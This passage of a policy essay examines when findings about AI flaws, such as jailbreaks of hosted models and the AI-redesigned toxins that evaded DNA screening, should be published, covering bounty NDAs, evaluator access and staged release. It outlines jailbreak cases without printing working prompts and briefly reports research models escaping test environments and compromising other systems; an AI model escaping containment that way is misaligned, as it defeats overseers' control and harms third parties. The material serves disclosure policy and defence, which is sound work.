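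Project Zero stopped judging fixes partly because it could not inspect code on vendors' servers. A jailbreak is easier to check from outside, since a tester can type it in again. But probing a model for harmful output breaks most developers' terms of use, so the tester needs permission. A developer that wanted more time could be slow to give it.

### Whether AI flaws are harder to fix than software bugs

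Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against applying the customs of software disclosure to AI. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics called for openness, using arguments from computer security. One of two master's students who had replicated the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

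Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the software analogy assumes that a fix is available. Publishing information about a danger helps attackers who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders only if a defence exists and is practical for them to put in place. Software usually meets both conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it.

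Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each affected building. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble this, because it takes advantage of how people behave. Criminals had recently committed fraud by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. That habit is useful, and no patch can remove it. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen to people's calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

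They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold companies to account.

This argument is mostly about weaknesses in society that AI can exploit, not flaws inside a model. It applies well to a finding that a model can imitate voices. A jailbreak is different, because the flaw is in the developer's system. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves say that a defence is easier to spread when it is centrally controlled, and give a change to a website's code as an example. A hosted model has the same advantage. The providers that fixed the side-channel flaw took about two to four months and did not need users to install anything.

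Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about jailbreaks. They write that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they learn of a jailbreak. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They give no figures on how often fixes succeed, so their claim is based mainly on their experience and on what such methods can do.

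Their own evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of harmful request) in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If a model has 200 of these and the developer blocks one, attackers have 199 left, unless the fix covers the whole class. Developers can probably fix most individual jailbreaks they hear about, but there is much less reason to think they can fix the underlying weakness.

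Software patches have turned out to protect users less completely than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that much of the harm in cybersecurity comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

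A developer that runs its own model avoids this problem because it can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, without publishing the change for attackers to study. The waiting period *w*, which in software gives users time to install a patch, instead gives testers of a hosted AI model time to try variants, check other products and warn other developers. Two weeks may often be enough for this.

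### A worked example of the best delay

*D* should balance the risk that an attacker finds the flaw while it is secret and unfixed against the harm from publishing it unfixed. A longer delay increases that risk, but it reduces the harm from publication by giving the developer more time to find a fix.

Imagine 100 similar findings, reported on the same day. Developers will never manage to fix 10 of them. Of the other 90, they fix half of those still open every 15 days. So 100 are open at the start, 55 after 15 days and 32.5 on average after 30. If the holders publish everything after *T* periods of 15 days, the expected harm is

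*H*(*T*) = *r* × (*U*₀ + *U*₁ + … + *U*ₜ₋₁) + *c* × *U*ₜ

where the last period *t* equals *T*, *Uₖ* is the number of findings still open after *k* periods, *r* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers an open finding during one period, and *c* is the harm from publishing one unfixed. The unit of harm is one rediscovery by an attacker.

This example uses *r* = 0.5%, which is about 11% a year and lies between the two 2017 estimates for software. It also sets *c* = 1, so that publishing an unfixed finding is as harmful as one rediscovery. With a delay of 30 days, the expected number of rediscoveries is 0.005 × (100 + 55) ≈ 0.8, and the holders publish 32.5 findings unfixed, for a total of 33.3. The table compares this case with one where the rediscovery rate is ten times as high.

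| Delay | Published unfixed | Harm at *r* = 0.5% | Harm at *r* = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 32.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| 60 days | 15.6 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| 90 days | 11.4 | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| 105 days | 10.7 | 11.9 | **23.1** |
| 150 days | 10.1 | **11.5** | 24.1 |
| 240 days | 10.0 | 11.7 | 27.0 |

The best delay is 150 days at the lower rediscovery rate and 105 days at ten times that rate. Waiting another 15 days is worthwhile as long as the fixes expected in that time would prevent more harm than the expected rediscoveries would cause. The supply of fixes halves every 15 days, so it takes a little over three such periods to fall to a tenth. The best delay therefore shortens by about a month and a half, rather than by a factor of ten.

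The harm also changes slowly around the best date. In both cases, a 90-day deadline keeps harm within 10% of the lowest possible level, so an evaluator who doesn't know the rediscovery rate could use it without adding much harm. A 30-day deadline causes much more harm because a third of the findings are still unmitigated at release. It makes sense only if developers work faster in response.

If publishing an unfixed finding did ten times as much harm as a rediscovery, the best delay at the higher rate would again be 150 days, because only the ratio of *r* to *c* affects the date. *c* could well be that high for a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste, but it could be below 1 for a software flaw that takes an expert weeks to exploit.

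The same calculation shows a weakness in the case for deadlines. Suppose the holders instead follow the mitigation rule, publishing only the findings that developers have fixed and keeping the rest secret until developers withdraw all the models after 360 days. At the lower rediscovery rate, the expected harm is then 2.1, far less than the 11.5 under the best fixed date. At the higher rate, it is 21, only slightly less than the 23.1 under the best fixed date.

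But this assumes that developers fix flaws just as quickly without a deadline. If they never fixed half the findings, the harm under the mitigation rule would rise to 6.5 at the lower rate and 65 at the higher one. When rediscovery is rare, it is hard to justify publishing unfixed findings by the risk of rediscovery alone. The case for publishing then depends on benefits this calculation omits, such as letting users protect themselves and letting customers choose another model. Secrecy is more dangerous than publishing when rediscovery is common and developers neglect flaws that nobody will publish.

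### Using open-weight models as a clock

A dangerous capability may never be mitigated, so the holder of the finding could instead promise to publish once an open-weight model has the same capability. Secrecy about what a hosted model can do protects people less once anyone can download a model that can do the same.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On that estimate, if a developer launched a leading model on 1 March and withheld a finding about its capabilities, open-weight models would catch up around 1 July.

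Four months is an average, and estimates for particular skills differ. In mid-2026 AISI put the lag in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. Public tests may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests on the forum LessWrong. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month average, the lag would be nearly eight months, and a finding published on 1 July would come out almost four months early.

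A model can also lag much further behind on one skill than it does on average. When AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 on turning software flaws into attacks, it was the best open-weight model but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI warns that its cyber results do not show how capable the model is in other areas, so a holder of a chemistry finding could not rely on them.

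It would be safer for the evaluator to run the withheld test on each leading open-weight model as it appears, and publish when one reaches the same score. This need not cost much. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison. Attackers can afford those prices too, so once an open model has caught up, cost will deter few of them.

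Even a confirmed match does not always make publication safe. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A capable open model may have been available for weeks without these attackers realising what it can do, and they would learn this from a report that names the capability.

Publishing can even become more dangerous once an open model matches the closed one. Suppose an evaluator finds a series of prompts that gets expert help with a cyberattack from a closed model. While only closed models can give that help, their developers can watch for the prompts and block them. Once an open model is equally capable, the same prompts may work on it, and nobody can block them there. The overall score may be safe to publish by then, even though publishing the prompts has become more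 dangerous.

If every company reasons this way, each could publish on the grounds that someone else's model already does the same thing, and together they would release far more than any would have released alone. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ignore the argument that others will soon publish the same result, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Finally, waiting for open models to catch up uses up time that defenders need. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. A hospital that learns of a new attack capability on the day anyone can download it has no time to prepare. The holder should therefore warn defenders well before open models catch up, even if the warning gives only the general result and the test itself stays secret for longer.

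## What is published at the deadline and what may stay secret

A release deadline doesn't have to cover every part of a finding, because attackers seldom need the facts that show how a developer behaved.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot, model M, would help people plan dangerous laboratory work. She gives 60 biology students a planning test about a harmless microbe that stands in for a dangerous one. Thirty use M with a jailbreak, and the other 30 use only a search engine. Thirteen students pass with M and six with the search engine. She could publish the study at several levels of detail.

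| Level of detail | In this example | Value to the public | Value to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain and severity | "Biology, high" | Shows that there is a problem | Low |
| Result | 13 of 30 passed with M, 6 of 30 without it | Shows how large the problem may be | Shows which model to try |
| Summary of method | The students' training, the time they had, the kind of test, the version of M | Lets readers weigh the result | Little more than the result |
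| Full method | The test design, the marking scheme, the ways she got better answers out of M | Lets other researchers repeat the test | Moderate |
| Prompts, outputs and data | The jailbreak, the questions, M's answers | Lets specialists check the marking | High |

The public needs the summary of method as well as the severity grade and the result. People can learn little from a grade alone, especially if the developer chose it. The result is more informative but can still mislead. "M more than doubled the pass rate" is true here, but with only 30 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 46 percentage points. With 300 in each group and the same pass rates, it would run from 16 to 31 points.

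To judge the developer, they also need to know when the evaluator reported the jailbreak, when the developer blocked it, and whether M was already on sale. Once the jailbreak has stopped working, this information is almost useless to an attacker.

The summary should describe what the jailbreak achieved but not how it worked. Even naming the language used, such as Gujarati in an attack on Llama, could reveal the method.

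### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a similar division for biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) assigns 18 kinds of information to three audiences. Eight of the 18 can go to a different audience depending on the results.

| Audience | Stays in this tier | May move, depending on the results | End date |
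| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, methods and results of public benchmarks, participants, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, analysis methodology, main findings | Not needed |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis, model enhancements | None |
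| Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer | Training data, private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities | For vulnerabilities only |

A threat model here is a description of how someone might carry out an attack. Enhancements are techniques that bring out more of a model's ability, such as giving it extra tools.

The Forum generally wants main findings to be public, except those that confirm a new biological threat or an exploitable vulnerability. If a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk. For model M, the published result could be "biology, high".

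Evaluators might also leave out M's name. The Forum advises against drawing attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. But it favours naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. Hiding the name makes it harder for attackers to find the model, but it also protects the developers who most need scrutiny.

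Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check such a claim. The advice makes sense, but combined with the other rules it would make public reports longer for safe models than for dangerous ones, and readers might learn to treat a short report as a sign that a model is dangerous.

Specific vulnerabilities are the only entry with an end date. The Forum says evaluators may share these more widely after a patch or after a preset time, and gives 12 months as an example. This permits release but doesn't require it, and "more widely" need not mean publicly. Elsewhere the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability "until fixed", with no time limit. Twelve months is also long for AI, since open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed ones by well under a year.

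Many experts wanted evaluators to publish their enhancement techniques, but there was too little agreement for the Forum to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators could instead publish the hours they spent or their general approach. This would show readers how hard the evaluator had tried without teaching them how to repeat the work.

### The protein-screening study

A team led by Microsoft had to decide what to publish and what to keep secret about a real finding. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer's order resembles a known toxin or a dangerous virus. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign the poison ricin, on a computer, in ways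 the software might not recognise.

They asked two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run thousands of these designs through their screening. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that in some cases the screening detected none of the ricin variants.

Horvitz writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the team worked confidentially on fixes for ten months with partners in several sectors. They borrowed the approach from computer security and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use.

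The team, which included Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a maker of screening software, also had to decide whom it could safely tell. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that it could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Keeping the secret from such people would have protected nobody, and some of them could help.

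The team expanded the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, with more than 70,000 redesigned versions. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the original tools varied a good deal and in some cases flagged barely any of the variants that looked most likely to work. The review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the tools flagged 97% of variants after the fix. Garcia de Jesus likewise reports in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that they missed about 3%. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

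The finding came out in steps.

| Date | Who learned of it | What they received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | The two DNA makers, then a few trusted contacts, some in government | The first results |
| About July 2024 | DNA makers worldwide, through their industry consortium | The vulnerability and the fix |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with many details left out |
| October 2025 | The public | A paper in *Science* with more detail |
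| October 2025 | Approved researchers | Sequences, screening results and code |

Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said on the podcast that the paper includes much of the information missing from the preprint. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would change the risk, given what people could already do with open-source tools. She added that readers found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data.

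Horvitz said the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that had been withheld. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work.

The authors chose managed access, in which an outside body decides who may see the sensitive material. That body is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit where Alexanian works. It holds the material in three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of whether the software caught each one, and the code. An attacker with enough skill could rebuild some of this, but having it ready-made would save them work.

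Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. Alexanian said most people with a legitimate reason should get access, including some without an institution, and that anyone IBBIS rejects will receive the reasons and can dispute them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access for the AI tools themselves.

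The terms for later release are much vaguer. Horvitz writes that the arrangement provides for declassification "when risks subside", but he gives no review date and no test for deciding when they have. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS could not continue. These provisions protect the data from loss or leaks, but they don't require anyone to release it.

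The public knows what the team found and how well the fix worked. But the team followed a mitigation rule with no deadline, which worked because the DNA makers cooperated and the team wanted to publish. Microsoft also had little to lose by publishing, since the failing software was not its own.

A later study by the same team shows another drawback of leaving out names. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports how four patched tools did on a harder version of the test. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper calls the suppliers Provider 1 to Provider 4, so a DNA maker choosing software can't tell which two did well. Naming them would also have shown attackers where to place an order, though that risk shrinks as customers install the upgrades. Several of the authors work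 for companies that make or use such tools.

Wittmann and colleagues put the new supplementary data under managed access at IBBIS too. They also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests current AI tools may struggle to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software. Such evidence might justify releasing some of the 2025 data, and a fixed review date would give someone a reason to consider doing so.

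### One finding released in stages

Suppose the evaluator records a jailbreak of model M on 1 March 2027, reports it to the developer that day, and sets a 90-day deadline. An outside custodian holds a copy of the file. After a week, the evaluator posts a notice that a finding exists, without saying what it is about.

> **8 March 2027.** Finding 2027-014. Developer: Company A. Recorded 1 March 2027. Release due 30 May 2027. Custodian: Organisation B. Hash of the file: [128 characters].

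At the deadline she publishes the result, the summary of method and the dates.

> Finding 2027-014, dated 30 May 2027, concerns biology and is rated high severity. With its safeguards bypassed, model M (version 2.1) helped 13 of 30 biology students pass a test of laboratory planning, compared with 6 of 30 students who had only a search engine. The true difference could be close to zero or as large as 46 percentage points. The students had four hours each and no specialist training, and the test concerned a harmless microbe. The marker did not know which students had used M. Company A began selling this version on 2 February. I reported the jailbreak on 1 March, and the company blocked it on 12 April. On 10 May an outside tester tried 100 variants, all of which failed. The full method, the jailbreak, the test questions and M's answers remain secret because they could help someone plan the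 same work with a dangerous microbe. The next review is on 26 November 2027.

Readers now know that the company took 42 days to block the jailbreak while customers were using the model, and that the evidence of biological help is suggestive but thin. The wording of the jailbreak and all details about the microbe remain secret. If the company had done nothing by 30 May, the notice would say so. That would embarrass the company and might attract attackers, but it would do less harm than printing the jailbreak.

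By November, part of the remaining material may be safe to release.

> At the first review of finding 2027-014, today, 26 November 2027, the test design, the marking scheme and the jailbreak are released, without the biological requests. An outside tester tried the jailbreak on every available version of M and on eight other models, three of them open-weight, and it failed on all of them. The test questions, M's answers and the ways of improving those answers stay secret for the reason given in May. The next review is on 26 November 2028.

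If the jailbreak had still worked on an open-weight model, the evaluator could have released the test design and kept the jailbreak secret for longer. The biological answers might stay secret for many years, because blocking a jailbreak or withdrawing a model doesn't make a correct laboratory plan harmless.

### Rules for renewable exemptions

The November notice keeps part of the finding secret after the deadline. A developer should not grant exemptions from release for findings about its own model, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for work has much the same conflict of interest. A small outside panel could decide whether the secrecy is justified, hearing evidence from both but giving neither a vote. At least one member should have the job of arguing for release.

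IBBIS provides a partial model. Its committee examines requests individually, and Microsoft's endowment means the programme doesn't depend on yearly donations. But an IBBIS employee co-wrote the study whose data it guards, which would matter more if the committee had to decide whether the authors' secrecy was still necessary than it does when the committee checks a stranger's credentials. There may soon be another candidate. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a biosecurity consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements and is setting up a standing group to coordinate the disclosure of flaws.

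A holder that wants to keep parts of a finding secret should apply in writing before the deadline, as US agencies must when they seek a declassification exemption. For each part, it should explain what a reader could do with it that they could not do with public material, the comparison Alexanian's team made. It should also explain why the mitigation hasn't removed the danger, and name an event that would make release safe. Embarrassment, legal liability and loss of sales should not count as grounds for secrecy. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) recommends a risk matrix and repeated review for such decisions.

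Each exemption needs an end date, but frequent reviews create a lot of work. Suppose a panel exempts part of each of 20 new findings a year, reviews every exemption every six months, and none of the exempted parts becomes safe to release. In the fifth year it would have to hold about 200 reviews. If each exemption instead lasted six months at first, then one year, then two, the panel would hold about 60. Longer terms could keep a harmless document secret for a year or two more than necessary, so anyone should be able to request an early review if circumstances change, such as when the developer withdraws the model.

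If the holder does not apply for a renewal on time, the panel could decide without the holder, using the custodian's copy, and record the missed date. This would prevent a holder from keeping a finding secret by not applying.

Readers should be able to follow all this in a public log. The entry for the invented finding might look like this.

| Finding | Still secret | Ground | Decision | Renewals | Next review |
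| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027-014 | Test questions, M's answers, ways of improving them | Could help plan work with a dangerous microbe | Panel, 4 votes to 1 | 1 | 26 November 2028 |

The log should also include the number of requests the panel refused. If the panel approved every request, outsiders would have a reason to look more closely, though the requests may all have been good.

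### When even the result is dangerous

The simplest safeguard against abuse would be to always publish the result and the summary at the deadline, and to allow exemptions only for the full method and the prompts, outputs and data. The protein study shows why this is too strict.

A 90-day deadline would have required the Microsoft team to publish the result around the start of 2024, about six months before DNA makers worldwide received the fix. A skilled reader would have learned from the result alone that the screening had a gap and that freely available AI tools could exploit it. The danger may have been small. Garcia de Jesus quotes James Diggans of Twist Bioscience as saying that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. But nobody could have been sure of that at the time, and the fix was on its way.

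A panel should therefore be able to postpone publication of the result too, under tighter limits. It could allow three months at a time, only while defenders are working on a fix they can describe, and for no more than 12 months after the evaluator recorded the finding. The Microsoft team could have met that limit by publishing its preprint about two months sooner, since it sent out the fix after about nine months and published after about fourteen.

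Twelve months would be too short for a finding that nobody can ever mitigate and whose result alone would help an attacker. Such findings may exist but are probably rare, because a sentence like "model M gives useful help with biology" contains little that an attacker can use. For most of them, the evaluator could publish the domain, the severity and the developer's name at 12 months, and leave the result to the panel.

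### Whether a summary gives the rest away

A capable AI model may be able to work out the secret part of a finding from the published part. One security analyst used a language model to turn a patch into a working attack in half an hour, starting from much less than a full description of the flaw. If attackers can do the same with a summary, withholding the more detailed versions offers little protection.

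A patch reveals an unusual amount, though, because it contains the repaired code. The summary of the M finding contains no part of the jailbreak or the answers. An attacker would learn that a jailbreak once existed, which they probably assumed already, but would still have to find one. A summary gives away much more when the idea is the whole secret, as it nearly was in the protein study.

Evaluators can test a summary before they publish it. They could recruit 20 skilled testers, give each a capable model, and ask them to reconstruct the secret material in a day. Ten would see the draft summary, and the other ten would see only the existence notice. If eight succeed with the summary and two without it, the summary reveals too much and the evaluator should cut it. If two succeed in each group, the summary probably adds little, although a test this small would detect only a large difference.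 The testers should work under the same secrecy terms as the evaluator, since some may reconstruct the material.

The test can't account for better models next year, and nobody can withdraw a summary once people have copied it. These problems matter less for a jailbreak, because the developer may have blocked it or retired the model by then. Biological information stays dangerous, so its summary should be shorter from the start. But a model that could reconstruct the information from a few sentences might also produce it without them, in which case keeping the summary secret would gain little time.

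### Whether exemptions bring burial back

The opposite worry is that a panel will renew every exemption. Its members have a strong incentive to, because people would blame them for an attack that followed a release but would hardly notice if a document stayed secret too long. Experts who spend their careers on biological threats may also be more cautious than the public would want.

The time limit matters more for the result than for prompts and data. If a panel renews an exemption for M's biological answers for 30 years, the public loses very little, because it has known since May 2027 what M did and how long the company took to respond. Repeatedly postponing the result would hide the developer's conduct as well.

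Managed access could also provide a check on the panel. Researchers who have read the secret material are well placed to notice if it has become harmless or if the stated ground for secrecy was never true. Their nondisclosure agreements should let them tell the panel and say publicly that they have asked for a review.

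## Who can be bound to publish, and what contracts and laws now require

Project Zero tests software that anyone can buy or download, so it doesn't need permission to publish. AI evaluators often depend on the developer for early access to a model, a version with its filters switched off, or their pay, and the developer can attach secrecy terms to any of these. Many other findings never leave the company because the developer's own staff make them.

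A release deadline therefore requires that the holder of a finding be free to publish, with no contract forbidding it, and also have a duty to publish. Without that duty, the holder may prefer to keep quiet. Project Zero was free to publish from the start and imposed the duty on itself.

### Independent researchers

A researcher with an ordinary account has not signed a confidentiality agreement, but she has accepted the developer's terms of use. Longpre and Appel point out that these may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, covers much safety testing. A 2024 study of seven leading developers, summarised by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that none fully protected outside researchers. Companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws, so she can publish but may lose her account.

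Of the 12 official reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allow reporters to disclose a flaw publicly, though only three let them stay anonymous. But several of the nine cover only conventional software vulnerabilities. As of May 2026, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its software bounty and asked researchers to email them instead.

Even for software flaws, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the confirmation. A researcher who follows these terms can't post a notice that the flaw exists, and might have to wait indefinitely to publish. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, its policy is to aim to publish within 30 or 45 days.

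Jailbreak bounties have stricter terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement in return for free access to a model with the company's current filters. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal almost anything else, including jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, and may keep and use it indefinitely.

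Anthropic has good reasons to keep the biology questions and the details of its filters secret, and some reason to keep secret a jailbreak it has already fixed. But the same terms cover harmless facts, such as how long the fix took. The published terms include no date or event that would end the secrecy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July 2026, and OpenAI could have counted a release deadline from that day. Instead, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme that month and doubled the top reward to $50,000. New participants must also sign an NDA, and the announcement gives no date for lifting it.

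Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". One reason is the $50,000 reward. Another is that people who refuse to sign have no safe way to report a biological jailbreak to either company. Some jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, so strict secrecy terms can lead to the publication of jailbreaks that still work. It is unclear whether someone who has signed may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

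### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened a more permissive programme in 2026, after the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open than the biology bounty because of government pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous.

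These terms resemble ordinary software disclosure, except that they set no default publication date if the two sides can't agree, so Anthropic could keep discussing the timing for months. A researcher who has signed nothing could lose patience and publish, but she would be deciding alone whether the jailbreak was still dangerous.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks could help set a release date. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores.

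Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity can fall over time. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been severe. One that let a model find it today would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A contract could require publication once a jailbreak drops to level 0.

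The scale would be misleading for decisions about release because secrecy lowers a jailbreak's rating. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easily attackers could find it, while a public one gets the full score. Anyone deciding whether to publish a jailbreak should therefore use the rating it would get once public.

### Contracted evaluators

Outside organisations that test a model before launch usually have better access than bounty hunters and more to lose by annoying the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected these testers' publication terms for models released in 2025, partly by surveying the companies.

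| Developer | What its outside evaluators could publish |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Independent tests of the released model freely; pre-release tests only with approval |
| xAI | Their own reports, after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own reports without approval, once the model was out |
| Google DeepMind | The company's staff wrote the reports from the evaluators' data |

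A right to publish "after company review" means little if the review has no time limit, because a developer could hold a report for a year without refusing permission. The Institute's summary mentions no time limit.

Z.ai's terms use the model's launch as the release date for findings. This is simple and easy to check, but the date never comes if a developer uses a model internally and never launches it. Unreleased models can also cause serious incidents. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside could have discovered or verified it.

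An evaluator who found a problem before launch could partly avoid OpenAI's approval rule by repeating the test on the public version and publishing that result. But she would no longer have access to the version without filters, and OpenAI might argue that she had used confidential information to decide what to test.

A developer can also loosen secrecy terms whenever it wants. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for software flaws. According to TNW's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, the findings at first stayed inside the programme. Anthropic later allowed, but did not require, partners to share them with regulators, the press and the public, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

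### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has company laptops and office space. Anthropic compares its members to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

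Anthropic gave METR unusually strong publication rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for material such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fixed the categories in advance, and that METR can object publicly if it thinks the company has cut too much, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

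Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level can publish without permission. METR was the only organisation at the highest level.

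METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, even without a veto, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

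METR writes that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information for this assessment, which is much broader than the categories in the October reports. The assessment may have had its own terms, or the press may have described the general arrangement too favourably. Either way, outsiders have to take much on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

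METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redactions are therefore shallow secrets, and a reader knows roughly what to ask for. METR's summary of the redactions gives no release date for any of the missing evidence. Setting a date would probably do Anthropic little harm, because the details of how a company trained its models in 2026 should be much less useful to a competitor in 2028.

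### Developers and the law

A developer can publish most findings about its own model without anyone's permission, but it is hard to require it to do so. Outsiders have no contract to enforce, and a company can usually change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, so a binding duty to publish has to come from the law.

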